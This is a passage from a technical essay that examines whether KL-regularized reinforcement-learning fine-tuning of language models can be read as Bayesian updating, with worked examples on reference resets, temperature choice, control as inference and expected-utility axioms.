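|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| After the reward for B | 0.396 | 0.538 | 0.066 |
| After the reward for C, with the reference reset | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 |
| After the reward for C, with the original reference kept | 0.366 | 0.183 | 0.451 |

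Resetting the reference gives the same policy as a single stage with both rewards. If the developers keep the original reference, the second optimum is π0 times exp(r₂/β), which does not contain the first reward at all. The odds of B against A return to 0.5, their value before any training. The second stage starts from a policy that favors B, but the starting point of training does not affect where the optimum lies. (A short second stage may stop before it reaches the optimum and so preserve some of the earlier gain. The calculation does not cover that case.)

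Developers who want to keep the original reference can avoid this by including the first reward in the second stage. An intermediate option is to split the penalty equally between the original reference and the first stage's policy. The optimum is then π0 times exp((r₁/2 + r₂)/β), so the first reward counts for half. None of these arrangements is irrational in itself, whereas a person who forgot earlier evidence whenever new evidence arrived would be making a mistake. For example, someone who trained a model to write formally for one client may want the next client's model to show no trace of it.

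Within a single stage of reinforcement learning, the reference usually seems to stay fixed. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) says the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also where optimization starts, and the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls that model a frequent choice. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on AI-assisted peer review, freezes the model from its first training stage and uses it as the reference for the second. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on materials for catalysts, penalizes departures from its first-stage supervised model, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also starts from a fixed reference. In *ReviewGuard* and *CatalyticMLLM*, the output of one stage becomes the reference for the next, as coherence assumes, but the first stage is ordinary supervised training and not an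 update on a reward.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some iterative methods instead take the current policy as the reference. NVIDIA resets the reference to a recent version of the policy when scores on held-out problems stop improving or fall. It says it does this because the KL term can come to dominate the objective, so that the policy hardly changes any more. That reason concerns the progress of training, not whether the result depends on how the rewards were grouped. These examples are too few to show which practice is more common when developers train on several rewards in turn.

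### Whether rewards add up

Coherence also assumes that losses add. Bissiri and colleagues defend this assumption for data by appealing to independence. In the 2018 paper, Bissiri and Walker define two pieces of information as independent if their losses add, so the assumption is true by definition, but the user must still decide when it applies.

Whether to add rewards together is a judgement about what is valuable, and developers often decide against it. The mathematics reward in *Scaling Up RL* is 1 if the final answer is right and properly formatted, and 0 otherwise. Adding equal rewards for correctness and format would give a wrong but properly formatted answer half the maximum, but under NVIDIA's rule it gets nothing. Similarly, a program receives a reward equal to the fraction of tests it passes, but gets zero if it fails to compile or runs for more than five seconds. Such a reward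 is not a sum of separate rewards for each criterion, so developers cannot reproduce it by training on the criteria one at a time. The theorem still covers the combined reward, but it gives no reason to combine the criteria by adding them.

Even where designers are willing to add rewards, the training algorithm may not add them. NVIDIA uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and standardizes their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If four responses earn 0, 0, 1 and 1, their standardized scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2 give the same scores. In the formula for π*, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, but in GRPO it has no effect. The coefficient on the KL penalty is therefore weighed against a reward that the algorithm rescales for every prompt and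 group, so the Gibbs form with the original r is at best a rough guide to the policy that training moves toward.

The premise about removing candidates (Assumption 2 above) transfers more easily to policies. Under π*, the odds of B against A do not depend on whether developers block response C. This is convenient, but developers may not always want it. If B is a shorter version of C, they may want most of C's probability to go to B, but the exponential rule divides it between A and B in proportion to their existing probabilities.

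### Using the same reward twice

Suppose that developers train on the rewards (0, 1, 2) with β = 1, reset the reference, and train on the same rewards again. The second optimum multiplies π0 by exp(r) twice, which gives exp(2r), so the result is the optimum for β = 0.5:

(0.072, 0.268, 0.660)

A third round gives (0.013, 0.128, 0.859), and n rounds are equivalent to one round with β/n.

In the hospital example, the corresponding step would be to enter the same three patients a second time. The probability of a four-minute median would rise from 0.867 to 0.982 although no one had observed another patient, which is plainly an error. The update rule cannot reveal the error, because updating twice on the same losses gives exactly the same result as updating once on the doubled losses. The statistician has to know from elsewhere that the second batch contains nothing new.

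For a policy, a second round of updating on the same reward need not be an error, because nobody claims that the round contains new information. The developers have decided to give the reward more weight. NVIDIA did something close to this when its first run became unstable and scores on held-out problems fell. It reset the reference and continued with the same tasks and settings in a second run, and the scores improved again. The second run counted its evidence twice if one reads the policy as a belief, but not if one reads it as a choice. Two later runs included two more resets. If every period between resets had reached its exact optimum, the three resets would have quadrupled the weight on the original rewards. Real training does not reach these optima, and NVIDIA also changed the data, the rewards and the number of sampled responses between runs, so the final model's improvement (nearly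 15 percentage points on mathematics, for instance) cannot be credited to the resets alone.

Developers may overlook how far a policy can move from the original π0 when the reference is reset repeatedly. In the example, the first round ends at a KL divergence of 0.297 from its reference, and the second ends at 0.241 from its own. These sum to 0.538, but the final policy's divergence from π0 is 1.061. KL divergences do not add up along a path, so a penalty that stays small in every round does not guarantee a small total departure.

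### How statisticians choose the weight

Coherence does not determine the loss weight w, so it does not settle how fast a statistician should learn or how hard a developer should optimize. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that this matters most when the posterior is a decision, because the weight then helps specify preferences. Statisticians have developed several ways to choose w, and these might seem to offer principled ways to choose β.

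Bissiri and colleagues suggest treating the prior as one piece of information and a single observation as another, and giving both the same expected loss. The loss from the prior at θ is the logarithm of how much less probable θ is than the prior's most probable value. The weight then solves

w · E[ l(θ, x) ] = E[ log( π(θ̂) / π(θ) ) ]

where θ̂ is the most probable value, and E averages over what the statistician expects of θ and x beforehand. Take the squared-error loss (θ − x)², a normal prior centered at zero, and observations that have mean θ and variance σ². The right-hand side is 1/2 whatever the variance of the prior, and the expected loss is σ², so w = 1/(2σ²). This is a reassuring answer, because exp(−(θ − x)²/(2σ²)) is what a normal likelihood with the same variance would contribute.

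The method requires a joint distribution for θ and x. When that is too hard to specify, Bissiri and colleagues estimate the expected loss from the sample by fitting θ to all observations but one and recording the loss on the one left out. The method also fails for a flat prior, because the right-hand side is then zero, so it could not have supplied a weight for the hospital example, where the three candidates were equally probable.

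A second method uses the data to find out how uncertain the parameter is. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, give each observation a random weight, find the parameter value that minimizes the weighted loss, and repeat this many times. If a few observations have a large influence, the minimizers will be widely scattered. Lyddon and colleagues then choose w so that, in large samples, the loss-based posterior contains as much information about the parameter as this scatter does. For a single parameter the formula reduces to

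w = J / I

where J is the average curvature of the loss at its minimum and I is the average square of its slope there. With the squared-error loss, J is 2 and I is 4σ², so the weight is again 1/(2σ²). The formula also removes the problem of units. Multiplying the loss by 60 multiplies J by 60 and I by 3,600, which divides w by 60 and leaves the posterior as it was.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted a standard linear model, which assumes constant noise variance, to data whose noise variance was not constant. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior favored ever more complicated models. To correct this, their SafeBayes method raises the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, and learns η from the data. For each candidate η, it scores how well the posterior from the earlier observations predicts each new one, and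 adds up the scores. It then uses the η with the best total.

These methods have different aims and can give very different results. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared four of them on simulated data, where the true parameter values are known. Two were SafeBayes and the method of Lyddon and colleagues. The others were a method by Holmes and Walker, which matches the information gained in an update to the gain expected under a correct model, and generalized posterior calibration, which resamples the data and adjusts η until 95% regions contain the estimate about 95% of the time. In one experiment they fitted a linear regression with four coefficients. The model assumed constant noise, but the true standard deviation was 1 for the top 5% of values of one predictor, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 0.01 for the bottom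 5%. They simulated 1,000 data sets of each size and recorded how often a region with 95% posterior probability contained the true coefficients.

| Method | Average η, 100 observations | Coverage | Average η, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized posterior calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
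| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

With 100 observations, the chosen rates differ by a factor of more than four, yet all of them give coherent updates. Generalized posterior calibration's success is unsurprising because it directly targets the quantity that Wu and Martin measured. They note that there is no formal proof that it works. The ranking also depends on the problem. When they estimated a simple mean with the wrong variance, the method of Lyddon and colleagues reached its target as reliably as generalized posterior calibration did, while the other two methods fell short under severe misspecification.

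The learning rate controls only the width of the intervals, so tuning it cannot fix intervals centered in the wrong place. In a medical example, Wu and Martin used a misspecified regression model to estimate the smallest improvement in a diagnostic measure that patients notice as beneficial. With the most severe misspecification and 400 observations, the 95% intervals from all four methods contained the true value less than 30% of the time because they were centered in the wrong place. When Wu and Martin dropped the regression model and used a loss that targets the quantity directly, generalized posterior calibration gave η = 0.23 and 96% coverage, while SafeBayes gave η = 0.97 and 62% coverage.

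### Why the temperature has no such calibration

Each method in the simulation compares the posterior with a sample, and a reward function alone provides no sample. The random weights of Lyddon and colleagues would apply to only one item, so every repetition would return C as the best response, with no scatter for the posterior to match. SafeBayes needs a next observation to predict. Coverage needs a true value that a region can contain or miss, and data sets that might have turned out differently. Developers who use a reward model could resample the human choices behind it and refit the model each time. This would usefully measure how uncertain the reward is, but they would still have to decide how to turn that uncertainty into a temperature.

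Some methods for setting w do not require a sample. Bissiri and Walker set λ so that λ times the prior expected loss equals the entropy of the prior, which measures how spread out it is. They take this loss from the information used to form the prior, but fine-tuning has no such loss. Suppose developers instead define a response's loss as the top reward, 2, minus the response's reward. The entropy of π0 is 0.898 and the expected loss is 1.5, so λ is 0.60 and β is 1.67. If they subtracted the reward from 3 instead, the expected loss would be 2.5 and β would be 2.78. Adding a constant to the loss does not change the update when β is fixed, so it should not change the choice of β either.

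Bissiri and colleagues also let the analyst fix w by imagining a data set and stating how far it would change the odds between two parameter values. Developers can set β in what looks like the same way. If they decide that a reward advantage of 2 should multiply the odds of a response by ten, then β has to be 2/log 10, or about 0.87. But they are deciding how often the model should give each response, whereas the analyst is judging the strength of evidence and can be too confident or too cautious. The developers may decide badly, but not by misjudging the strength of evidence.

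In practice, developers seem to set the temperature β by its effects on training. *Scaling Up RL* uses 0.0001 and recommends a small penalty because it stabilizes learning and keeps the model's responses varied. *ReviewGuard* uses 0.1 to balance reward against the stability of the generated text. *Target Policy Optimization* uses 0.001 for a set of school mathematics problems and 0.04 for one set of GRPO experiments, in which removing the penalty made errors increase over training when rewards were rare. These values are hard to compare because the papers scale the reward and measure the divergence differently. *Scaling Up RL* also cites several groups that argue for dropping the penalty. Doing so sets β to 0, so the Gibbs form no longer exists and the theorem does not apply.

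Developers could still choose β in a way that resembles the statistical methods, by training with several values and asking people to judge the resulting responses. The judgements would be new data about the quality that the reward is supposed to measure, and they could show that one value works better than another. Developers could also use the same judgements to test a policy chosen another way, whether or not it had the exponential form.

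## Reading the reward as evidence

A reward function comes with no data corresponding to the hospital's waiting times. Researchers who describe fine-tuning as Bayesian inference instead condition the reference policy on the event that a response is "optimal", and they assume that the probability of this event rises with the response's reward. If this is a legitimate use of conditional probability, π* is already a posterior in the ordinary sense and does not need the uniqueness theorem.

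### Conditioning on being optimal

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews a framework called control as inference, which turns planning into a question about probabilities. An agent takes a series of actions and receives a reward at each step. Levine adds to each step t a variable O_t, which equals 1 if the step is optimal and 0 if it is not, and sets

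p(O_t = 1 | state, action) = exp(reward)

Levine then supposes that every step was optimal and asks which actions the agent probably took. The rewards must be zero or negative, or the exponential would exceed 1. He grants that the formula may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it by the posterior it leads to. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the plan with the highest total reward is the most probable, and other plans become exponentially less probable as their total reward falls.

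Korbak and colleagues apply this to language models by treating a whole response as one action and the reference policy as the prior. To make the rewards nonpositive, one can subtract a constant m that is at least as large as the highest reward. The response y is then optimal with probability exp((r(y) − m)/β), and Bayes' rule gives

p(y | O = 1) = π0(y) · exp((r(y) − m)/β) / p(O = 1)

The factor exp(−m/β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It cancels, and what remains is π*.

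The running example has π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. With m = 2, responses A, B and C are optimal with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying these by π0 gives 0.081, 0.110 and 0.100, which sum to 0.292. Dividing by this sum gives (0.279, 0.379, 0.343), as before.

Training also has a place in this picture. For any policy π,

log p(O = 1) ≥ (expected value of (r − m)/β under π) − KL(π‖π0)

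The right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective J divided by β, minus a constant. Such an expression is called an evidence lower bound, and variational inference maximizes it to approximate a posterior that cannot be computed directly. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is therefore variational inference for the posterior given O = 1. This derivation is correct, so any doubt about the conclusion has to be about the event O = 1.

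### What the reading explains

Korbak and colleagues think their account explains the KL penalty, because the penalty follows from the prior in Bayes' rule instead of being added to reward maximization as a correction.

Proponents of the Bayesian account also value that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse. The target is then the reference policy with all cursing responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Developers can fine-tune a model towards this target, or sample from the reference model and discard any response that contains a curse. On the Bayesian account, these are two ways to compute the same posterior.

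Korbak and colleagues' last argument compares training methods. Maximizing reward without a divergence penalty makes models degenerate. Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution in a way not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized training. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it approaches a target distribution, and that reward maximization contributes little to its success.

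Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends the idea to a model's whole development. He describes each stage as conditioning on another piece of evidence about what people want, with the posterior from one stage becoming the prior for the next. He also argues that developers can never be certain they have the right reward function, and that human text is a useful prior because it contains a lot of implicit information about human preferences.

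Recent work still makes this claim. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, call exp(r/β) a likelihood and describe it as the probability of being optimal. They use this idea to steer agents whose parameters they cannot change. Several copies of an agent work on a task in parallel, and the algorithm periodically drops unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones, so the surviving copies approximate a sample from π*. They report better results than prompting alone on tasks in online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, and better results than GRPO training when they allow enough computation. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, also derive training methods for language models from control as inference. Fan more cautiously calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood".

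These are good reasons to think of fine-tuning as approaching a target distribution, but much weaker reasons to think of the reward as evidence. The sampling algorithm of Hwang and colleagues, for instance, requires a nonnegative weight for each course of action and would work just as well if the weights were not probabilities of anything. So would discarding responses at random according to their weights. The success of such methods shows that the Gibbs form is a usable target, but it does not show that anyone has observed an event.

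### When a loss-based update is a belief

McAlinn and Takanashi prove a theorem about when the general Bayesian update is ordinary conditioning. Suppose a statistician has a loss l(θ, x) for every possible observation x and updates with weight w. The result is a belief posterior for every x if and only if there is a likelihood p(x; θ) such that

l(θ, x) = −(1/w) · log p(x; θ) + c(x)

where the term c(x) may depend on the data but not on θ. The proof is short. Two updates from the same prior agree exactly when their multipliers, exp(−w · l(θ, x)) and p(x; θ), differ by a factor that is the same for every θ. This factor may change from one observation to another, and taking logarithms turns it into c(x).

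They give an example of a loss that fails, x²/(2σ²), where x is an observation and σ measures how spread out the data are. A larger σ lowers this loss for every x except zero, so practically every observation moves probability towards larger values of σ. A person's beliefs cannot behave like this, because her possible posteriors, weighted by how probable she considers each observation beforehand, have to average out to her prior. If she knew in advance that the data would move her towards larger values, she should have moved already. The normal likelihood avoids the problem because its negative logarithm also contains log σ, which penalizes large values.

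McAlinn and Takanashi check a loss by summing exp(−w · l(θ, x)) over all possible observations x, or integrating if the data are continuous, and seeing whether the total is the same for every θ. The absolute loss |θ − x| passes if x can be any real number, because the total is 2/w for every θ. The loss for σ fails because its total grows in proportion to σ.

However, the test as they state it is too strict, because it leaves out the term c(x) in their theorem. Suppose that x is either 0 or 1, and that two values of θ give x = 1 the probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss and w = 1, both totals are 1. Adding log 2 to the loss whenever x = 1 halves the exponential for x = 1, so the totals become 0.9 and 0.7, but neither posterior changes. The correct test is whether some positive factor a(x), the same for every θ, can make all the totals equal to 1. The absolute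 loss still passes, and the loss for σ still fails.

### Why every bounded reward passes

The test looks demanding because it covers every observation that could have occurred. A reward function provides a multiplier for one observation only, O = 1, and leaves O = 0 unspecified. One can therefore give O = 0 whatever probability remains:

p(O = 0 | y) = 1 − exp((r(y) − m)/β)

The two probabilities add up to 1 for every response, so the reward passes the test. It only needs an upper bound, so that a suitable m exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) uses the same device, noting that bounded rewards can be shifted and rescaled so that none is above zero.

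Every bounded reward passes, so passing doesn't show that a reward is good. If developers reversed the rewards in the running example, so that A scored 2 and C scored 0, the resulting policy would still be a posterior given O = 1. The same would be true if they rewarded insulting the reader.

Reading the reward as evidence also doesn't favor the KL penalty over other penalties. Penalizing with half the chi-squared divergence gave the policy (0.300, 0.450, 0.250), which multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C in π0 by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Conditioning π0 on an event that has probability 0.2 given A, 0.6 given B and 1 given C gives exactly the same policy. The same construction works for any policy that never exceeds some fixed multiple of the reference. An opponent of the KL penalty can therefore claim, on the same grounds as a supporter, to be doing Bayesian inference.

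Levine's defence of his formula has a related limitation. Choosing the event's probabilities to produce a particular posterior is reasonable if the aim is to make the tools of statistical inference available. But an event whose probabilities were chosen this way is not an independent reason to adopt that posterior.

The unspecified outcome also gives a way to tell an invented event from a real one, since anyone who can learn that a real event happened can also learn that it did not. In the running example with m = 2, conditioning on O = 0 gives the policy (0.732, 0.268, 0). With m = 3, it gives (0.639, 0.291, 0.071). Both values of m give the same policy after O = 1 but different policies after O = 0, and neither the reward function nor training could determine which is right.

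### The probability of being optimal

Under this reading, the normalizing constant is p(O = 1), the probability that a response drawn from π0 is optimal. In the running example, it is 0.292 if we subtract 2 from the rewards and 0.107 if we subtract 3, but the policy is the same in both cases. In RLHF, people's choices determine only differences between rewards, so they cannot determine the constant.

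In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the normalizing constant is the probability a model assigned to the data, and statisticians compare models by the ratio of these probabilities, called the Bayes factor. McAlinn and Takanashi show that loss-based updates don't provide such a measure. Adding a term c(x) to one model's loss doesn't change its posterior but multiplies its constant by exp(−w · c(x)), so the analyst can give the ratio any positive value. A developer who used the normalizing constant Z to decide which of two reward functions was better supported could reverse the result by adding 5 to every reward in one of them.

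The constants of two reference policies can still be compared if both are used with the same reward function and the same m, because their ratio then does not depend on m. At β = 1, a uniform reference policy over A, B and C has a constant 1.72 times that of π0. But this ratio compares the best attainable values of the objective, β log Z, not how probable each reference policy made some observation. It also depends on the temperature, and is 2.54 at β = 0.5.

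One might fix m by always subtracting the highest reward. McAlinn and Takanashi consider the corresponding convention for losses and conclude that the constant then measures how much is lost by staying near the baseline, compared with the best available fit. In the running example, the constant is 0.292. Its negative logarithm is 1.232, which is the gap between the top reward of 2 and the best attainable objective of 0.768. The constant is meaningful as a measure of this gap, but it works poorly as a probability of optimality. If there were a fourth response with reward 3 and a reference probability of one in a million, the policy would barely change, but the supposed probability that a typical response is optimal would fall from 0.292 to 0.107. Also, with a real language model, nobody knows the highest reward over all possible texts.

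### Conditioning on a correct answer

The event "optimal" is defined only by the formula, so it helps to try events that developers could observe. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the obvious candidate is that the answer is correct. In the earlier mathematics example, the checking program gives 1 to C and 0 to A and B.

Conditioning π0 on a correct answer leaves only C, while the Gibbs policy at β = 1 gives C a probability of just 0.232. With m = 1, a right answer is certain to be optimal, and a wrong answer is optimal with probability exp(−1), or 0.37. (With a larger m, both probabilities shrink by the same factor.) The Gibbs policy is thus the result of conditioning on a check that lets wrong answers through 37% as often as right ones, which does not describe the program. Lower temperatures make the imaginary check stricter:

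| β | Probability that a wrong answer passes | Probability of C under π* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.451 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.943 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.9996 |

As β approaches zero, the policy approaches exact conditioning on correctness. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities from π0, so the limiting policy need not always give the same response. With a coefficient as small as NVIDIA's 0.0001, the exact optimum for a 0/1 reward would be practically indistinguishable from this limit, though NVIDIA's algorithm rescales rewards and need not reach that optimum. Conditioning is therefore a good description of the policy when β is small and the rewards come from a reliable checker. At β = 1, a developer would need some other reason to allow wrong answers.

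### Conditioning on winning a comparison

In RLHF, developers commonly fit the reward model by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y to response z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

A natural event is therefore that the response wins a comparison. Suppose the opponent is a fixed response with reward 1. Then A, B and C win with probabilities 0.269, 0.5 and 0.731, and conditioning π0 on a win gives

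(0.420, 0.390, 0.190)

instead of the Gibbs policy (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). The overall probability of a win is 0.384, and this number has a definite meaning. Adding a constant to every reward, including the opponent's, does not change it.

With the same rewards and the same reference, conditioning on a win multiplies the odds of C against A by 2.7, while the Gibbs policy multiplies them by 7.4. The win is weaker evidence for C because even A beats this opponent fairly often.

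Against a stronger opponent with reward 5, all three responses usually lose, and conditioning on the rare win gives (0.284, 0.381, 0.335), which is close to the Gibbs policy. When the opponent's advantage is large, the Bradley–Terry probability is nearly exp(r(y) − r(z)), so the policy approaches the Gibbs form as the opponent's reward increases. The Gibbs policy at β = 1 can therefore be read as conditioning on a win against an opponent that almost never loses. At β = 0.5, the response would have to win two such comparisons, judged independently.

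This interpretation gives the reward likelihood a more definite meaning than "optimality", but it depends on the Bradley–Terry model being right about extremely lopsided comparisons. Human choices provide little information about those, since upsets are rare. The interpretation also does not explain why one should condition on such an upset rather than on an ordinary win.

De Vries and colleagues treat the choice of event as part of the design of a training method. They replace the variable O with the outcome of a comparison within a batch of sampled courses of action, such as a ranking or the winner. Conditioning on the ranking of a pair leads to the direct preference optimization objective, while conditioning on the winner of a batch leads to GRPO after a further approximation. Conditioning is therefore compatible with many policies until someone specifies the event and its probabilities.

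### When the reward depends on chance

So far each response has had one known reward. If an agent books a flight or runs a program, the reward may also depend on events outside its control. Conditioning and the KL-regularized objective can then give different policies.

Suppose an agent has two options, each with reference probability one half. The safe option always earns a reward of 1. The risky option earns 0 or 1.6 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.8. Let β = 0.5.

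The KL-regularized objective contains the expected reward, so its optimum gives the options weights of exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.95. This favors the safe option by about 1.5 to 1. Conditioning on O = 1 requires the probability of that event given each option, which is an average over the chance outcomes. Leaving out the common constant, the risky option's weight is

(exp(0/0.5) + exp(1.6/0.5)) / 2 = (1 + 24.53) / 2 = 12.77

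Conditioning therefore favors the risky option by about 1.7 to 1.

The posterior given by Bayes' rule is correct. Given that the outcome was optimal, it is more probable that the agent took the risky option. The gamble also very probably succeeded, since the reward was 1.6 in 96% of the cases with the risky option and O = 1. But an agent that adopts this posterior as its policy will still win the gamble only half the time, because its policy does not change the gamble's odds.

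Levine identifies this problem and warns that an agent might take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. His remedy is to use variational inference to approximate the posterior with a distribution that can change the agent's choices but not the probabilities of the chance events. In the example, this restores the weights 7.39 and 4.95 and favors the safe option again. However, the result is no longer the posterior probability of each option given O = 1, and more computation would not bring it closer to that posterior. When there are chance events, developers have to choose between exact conditioning and the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective.

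Hwang and colleagues face this choice because their agents use tools whose results may be random. Their derivation treats the agent and its environment as a single process and averages the exponential of future reward over all possible futures. Taken literally, this is the weighting that favored the risky option. But to save computation, they train the model that predicts an agent's prospects to estimate total future reward instead of the logarithm of its average exponential. In this step, their practical method is therefore closer to expected reward than their theory is.

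De Vries and colleagues show that, for normally distributed rewards, exponential weighting at a temperature of 1 values an option with mean μ and variance σ² as if it always gave a reward of μ + σ²/2. (Such rewards have no upper bound, so the exponential is a weight here, not a probability.) They tested their analysis on a simulated choice between an option with an average reward of 10 and a much noisier one with an average reward of 0. By the formula, exponential weighting should prefer the worse option once its variance exceeds that of the better option by more than 20. Among the methods they compared, the one with exponential weights settled on the worse option fastest as the noise grew. GRPO, which uses average rewards, found the better option as long as they lowered its learning rate for noisier rewards.

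### The probability that an action is best

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that control as inference does not give the correct probability that each action is the best one. An agent that is still learning about its environment ought to know this probability, and a posterior over "optimality" sounds as though it would contain it.

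Their example has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives the same reward, either 2 or −2, but the agent does not know which. Each of the others gives slightly less than 1. Because the agent chooses repeatedly, it should try action 2 early. A single trial loses at most 3 compared with action 1, and afterwards the agent knows which action to keep choosing.

The version of control as inference that O'Donoghue and colleagues examine weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward. In an example with ten actions, the eight inferior ones each give a reward of 0.99, and the two possible values of action 2 are equally probable, so its expected reward is 0. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses action 2 with probability 0.04, although action 2 has a 0.5 probability of being the best. It chooses one of the eight inferior actions with probability 0.85, although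 it knows that none of them can be the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues write that the posterior "does not generally bear any close relationship" to the agent's actual probability that an action is optimal. They contrast this method with Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, and so would choose action 2 half the time.

Defenders can reply that fine-tuning usually starts from a reward function that the developers already have, so there is nothing of this kind to explore. O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that the framework has produced good algorithms for problems where exploration is not the main difficulty. But defenders who reply this way can no longer use "optimal" in its ordinary sense. When the rewards are known, the probability that A is the best response in the running example is 0, while the formula gives 0.135 with m = 2.

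O'Donoghue and colleagues also propose a repair, a small modification that turns the framework into K-learning, an algorithm they prove performs well. A simple calculation suggests that the unmodified version lacks an incentive to explore uncertain actions. Averaging the exponential over the two possible rewards of action 2, instead of taking the exponential of their average, raises the action's weight from 1 to 3.76, and the agent then tries it 13% of the time. This is still not the probability that action 2 is the best, but uncertainty about its reward now makes the agent more likely to try it.

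This is the same averaging that favored the gamble in the two-option example. De Vries and colleagues explain that, in the methods they study, a preference for variable rewards can encourage useful exploration when the variation reflects what the agent does not know, but distorts the policy when the variation is irreducible chance. Someone who conditions on optimality therefore needs to know the source of the uncertainty, which the reward likelihood does not specify.

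### When the reading is literally true

In some cases the objections do not apply. Korbak and colleagues mention a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose that half of all readers accept response A, 90% accept B and everyone accepts C. The event is that a randomly chosen reader accepts the response, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. With β = 1, the optimal policy is

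(0.448, 0.403, 0.149)

Anyone could check this by sampling from π0, showing each response to a random reader, and counting the responses that readers accept. The normalizing constant, 0.67, is the share of responses that readers accept. We can't subtract a constant from the rewards, because that would misstate how many readers accept each response. Conditioning on rejection is also well defined and gives the distribution (0.909, 0.091, 0).

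The temperature also has a meaning. At β = 0.5, the policy is (0.304, 0.493, 0.203), which is what we get by conditioning on acceptance by two independently chosen readers. In general, the policy is an exact conditional distribution whenever the reward equals β times the log-probability of a real event, up to an additive constant. Using β = 0.5 to describe acceptance by a single reader would be a factual error, whereas for an arbitrary reward it only expresses a different preference.

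This makes π* a true statement about samples from the reference model. For it to be a belief about something else, the reference policy also has to be a real predictive distribution for that thing. Suppose that exactly one of the answers A, B and C is correct, and that π0 gives well-founded probabilities for which one it is. The checking program now makes mistakes: it rejects a correct answer, or accepts a wrong one, with probability ε, independently for each answer. It accepts C and rejects A and B. If C is correct, the program has made no mistakes. If A is correct, it has made two, since it rejected A and accepted C, and the same is true for B. The data therefore favor C over each of the others by a factor of

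((1 − ε) / ε)²

The posterior has the Gibbs form with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and the error rate ε determines the temperature, β = 1 / (2 · log((1 − ε)/ε)). An error rate of 5% gives β = 0.17 and raises the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.976. A temperature of 1 would be right for a program that errs 38% of the time. The reward here is evidence in the full sense because the program's verdicts are observations that could have come out differently, and developers could measure ε on problems with known answers.

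These conditions are hard to meet. Korbak and colleagues admit that their perspective so far offers little guidance on settings such as β. It would offer that guidance if the reward came with a known event and a measured error rate. A reward model's helpfulness score, or a total that combines several criteria, is not a log-probability until someone defines an event for it and checks the probabilities.

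Even a genuine belief posterior is not necessarily a good policy. With the 5% error rate, a model that samples its answer from the posterior is right about 95% of the time, while one that always answers C is right about 98% of the time. If correctness is all that matters, the developers should have the model always give the most probable answer under the posterior.

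## Deriving the policy from axioms about choice

Even if π* expresses no belief, one can defend it as a choice, or what McAlinn and Takanashi call a decision posterior. The preferences behind that choice might follow from principles as plausible as those behind Bayes' rule, but the best-known principles of rational choice count against π*.

### Why expected utility recommends a single response

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory concerns a person who ranks lotteries. Suppose her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose it also satisfies independence, meaning that if she prefers lottery q to lottery r, she also prefers a coin toss between q and s to a toss of the same coin between r and s, for any lottery s and any weighting of the coin. Then she ranks lotteries by their average utility under some utility function.

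McAlinn and Takanashi apply this result to policies. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some single response is always at least as good as any mixture. Randomizing is harmless only between responses that tie for best. In the running example, with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, someone whose utility is the reward should always answer C. A spread-out policy such as π* = (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) can never be the unique optimum under such preferences.

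The KL-regularized objective J avoids this result by violating independence. Always answering C has a value of −0.303 and always answering A has a value of −0.511, so C ranks above A. Mixing each policy half and half with C reverses the ranking, because the KL penalty is not linear in the probabilities. Mixing C with itself leaves the value at −0.303, while mixing A with C gives a policy that chooses A and C equally often and has a value of 0.286.

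Whether this is a defect depends on what the developers value. If the model gives one response to one reader, it is hard to see how a chance of A could improve on C. But a deployed model answers many readers, and developers may care about the responses as a whole. Suppose there are two readers, and the developers value the pair of responses at its average reward, plus 1 if the responses differ. The best policy is then (0, 0.25, 0.75), with a value of 2.125, while always answering C is worth 2. These developers' preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms when the outcomes are pairs of responses. They randomize only because the model's response to one reader cannot depend on its response to the other. If it could, giving B to one reader and C to the other would be worth 2.5.

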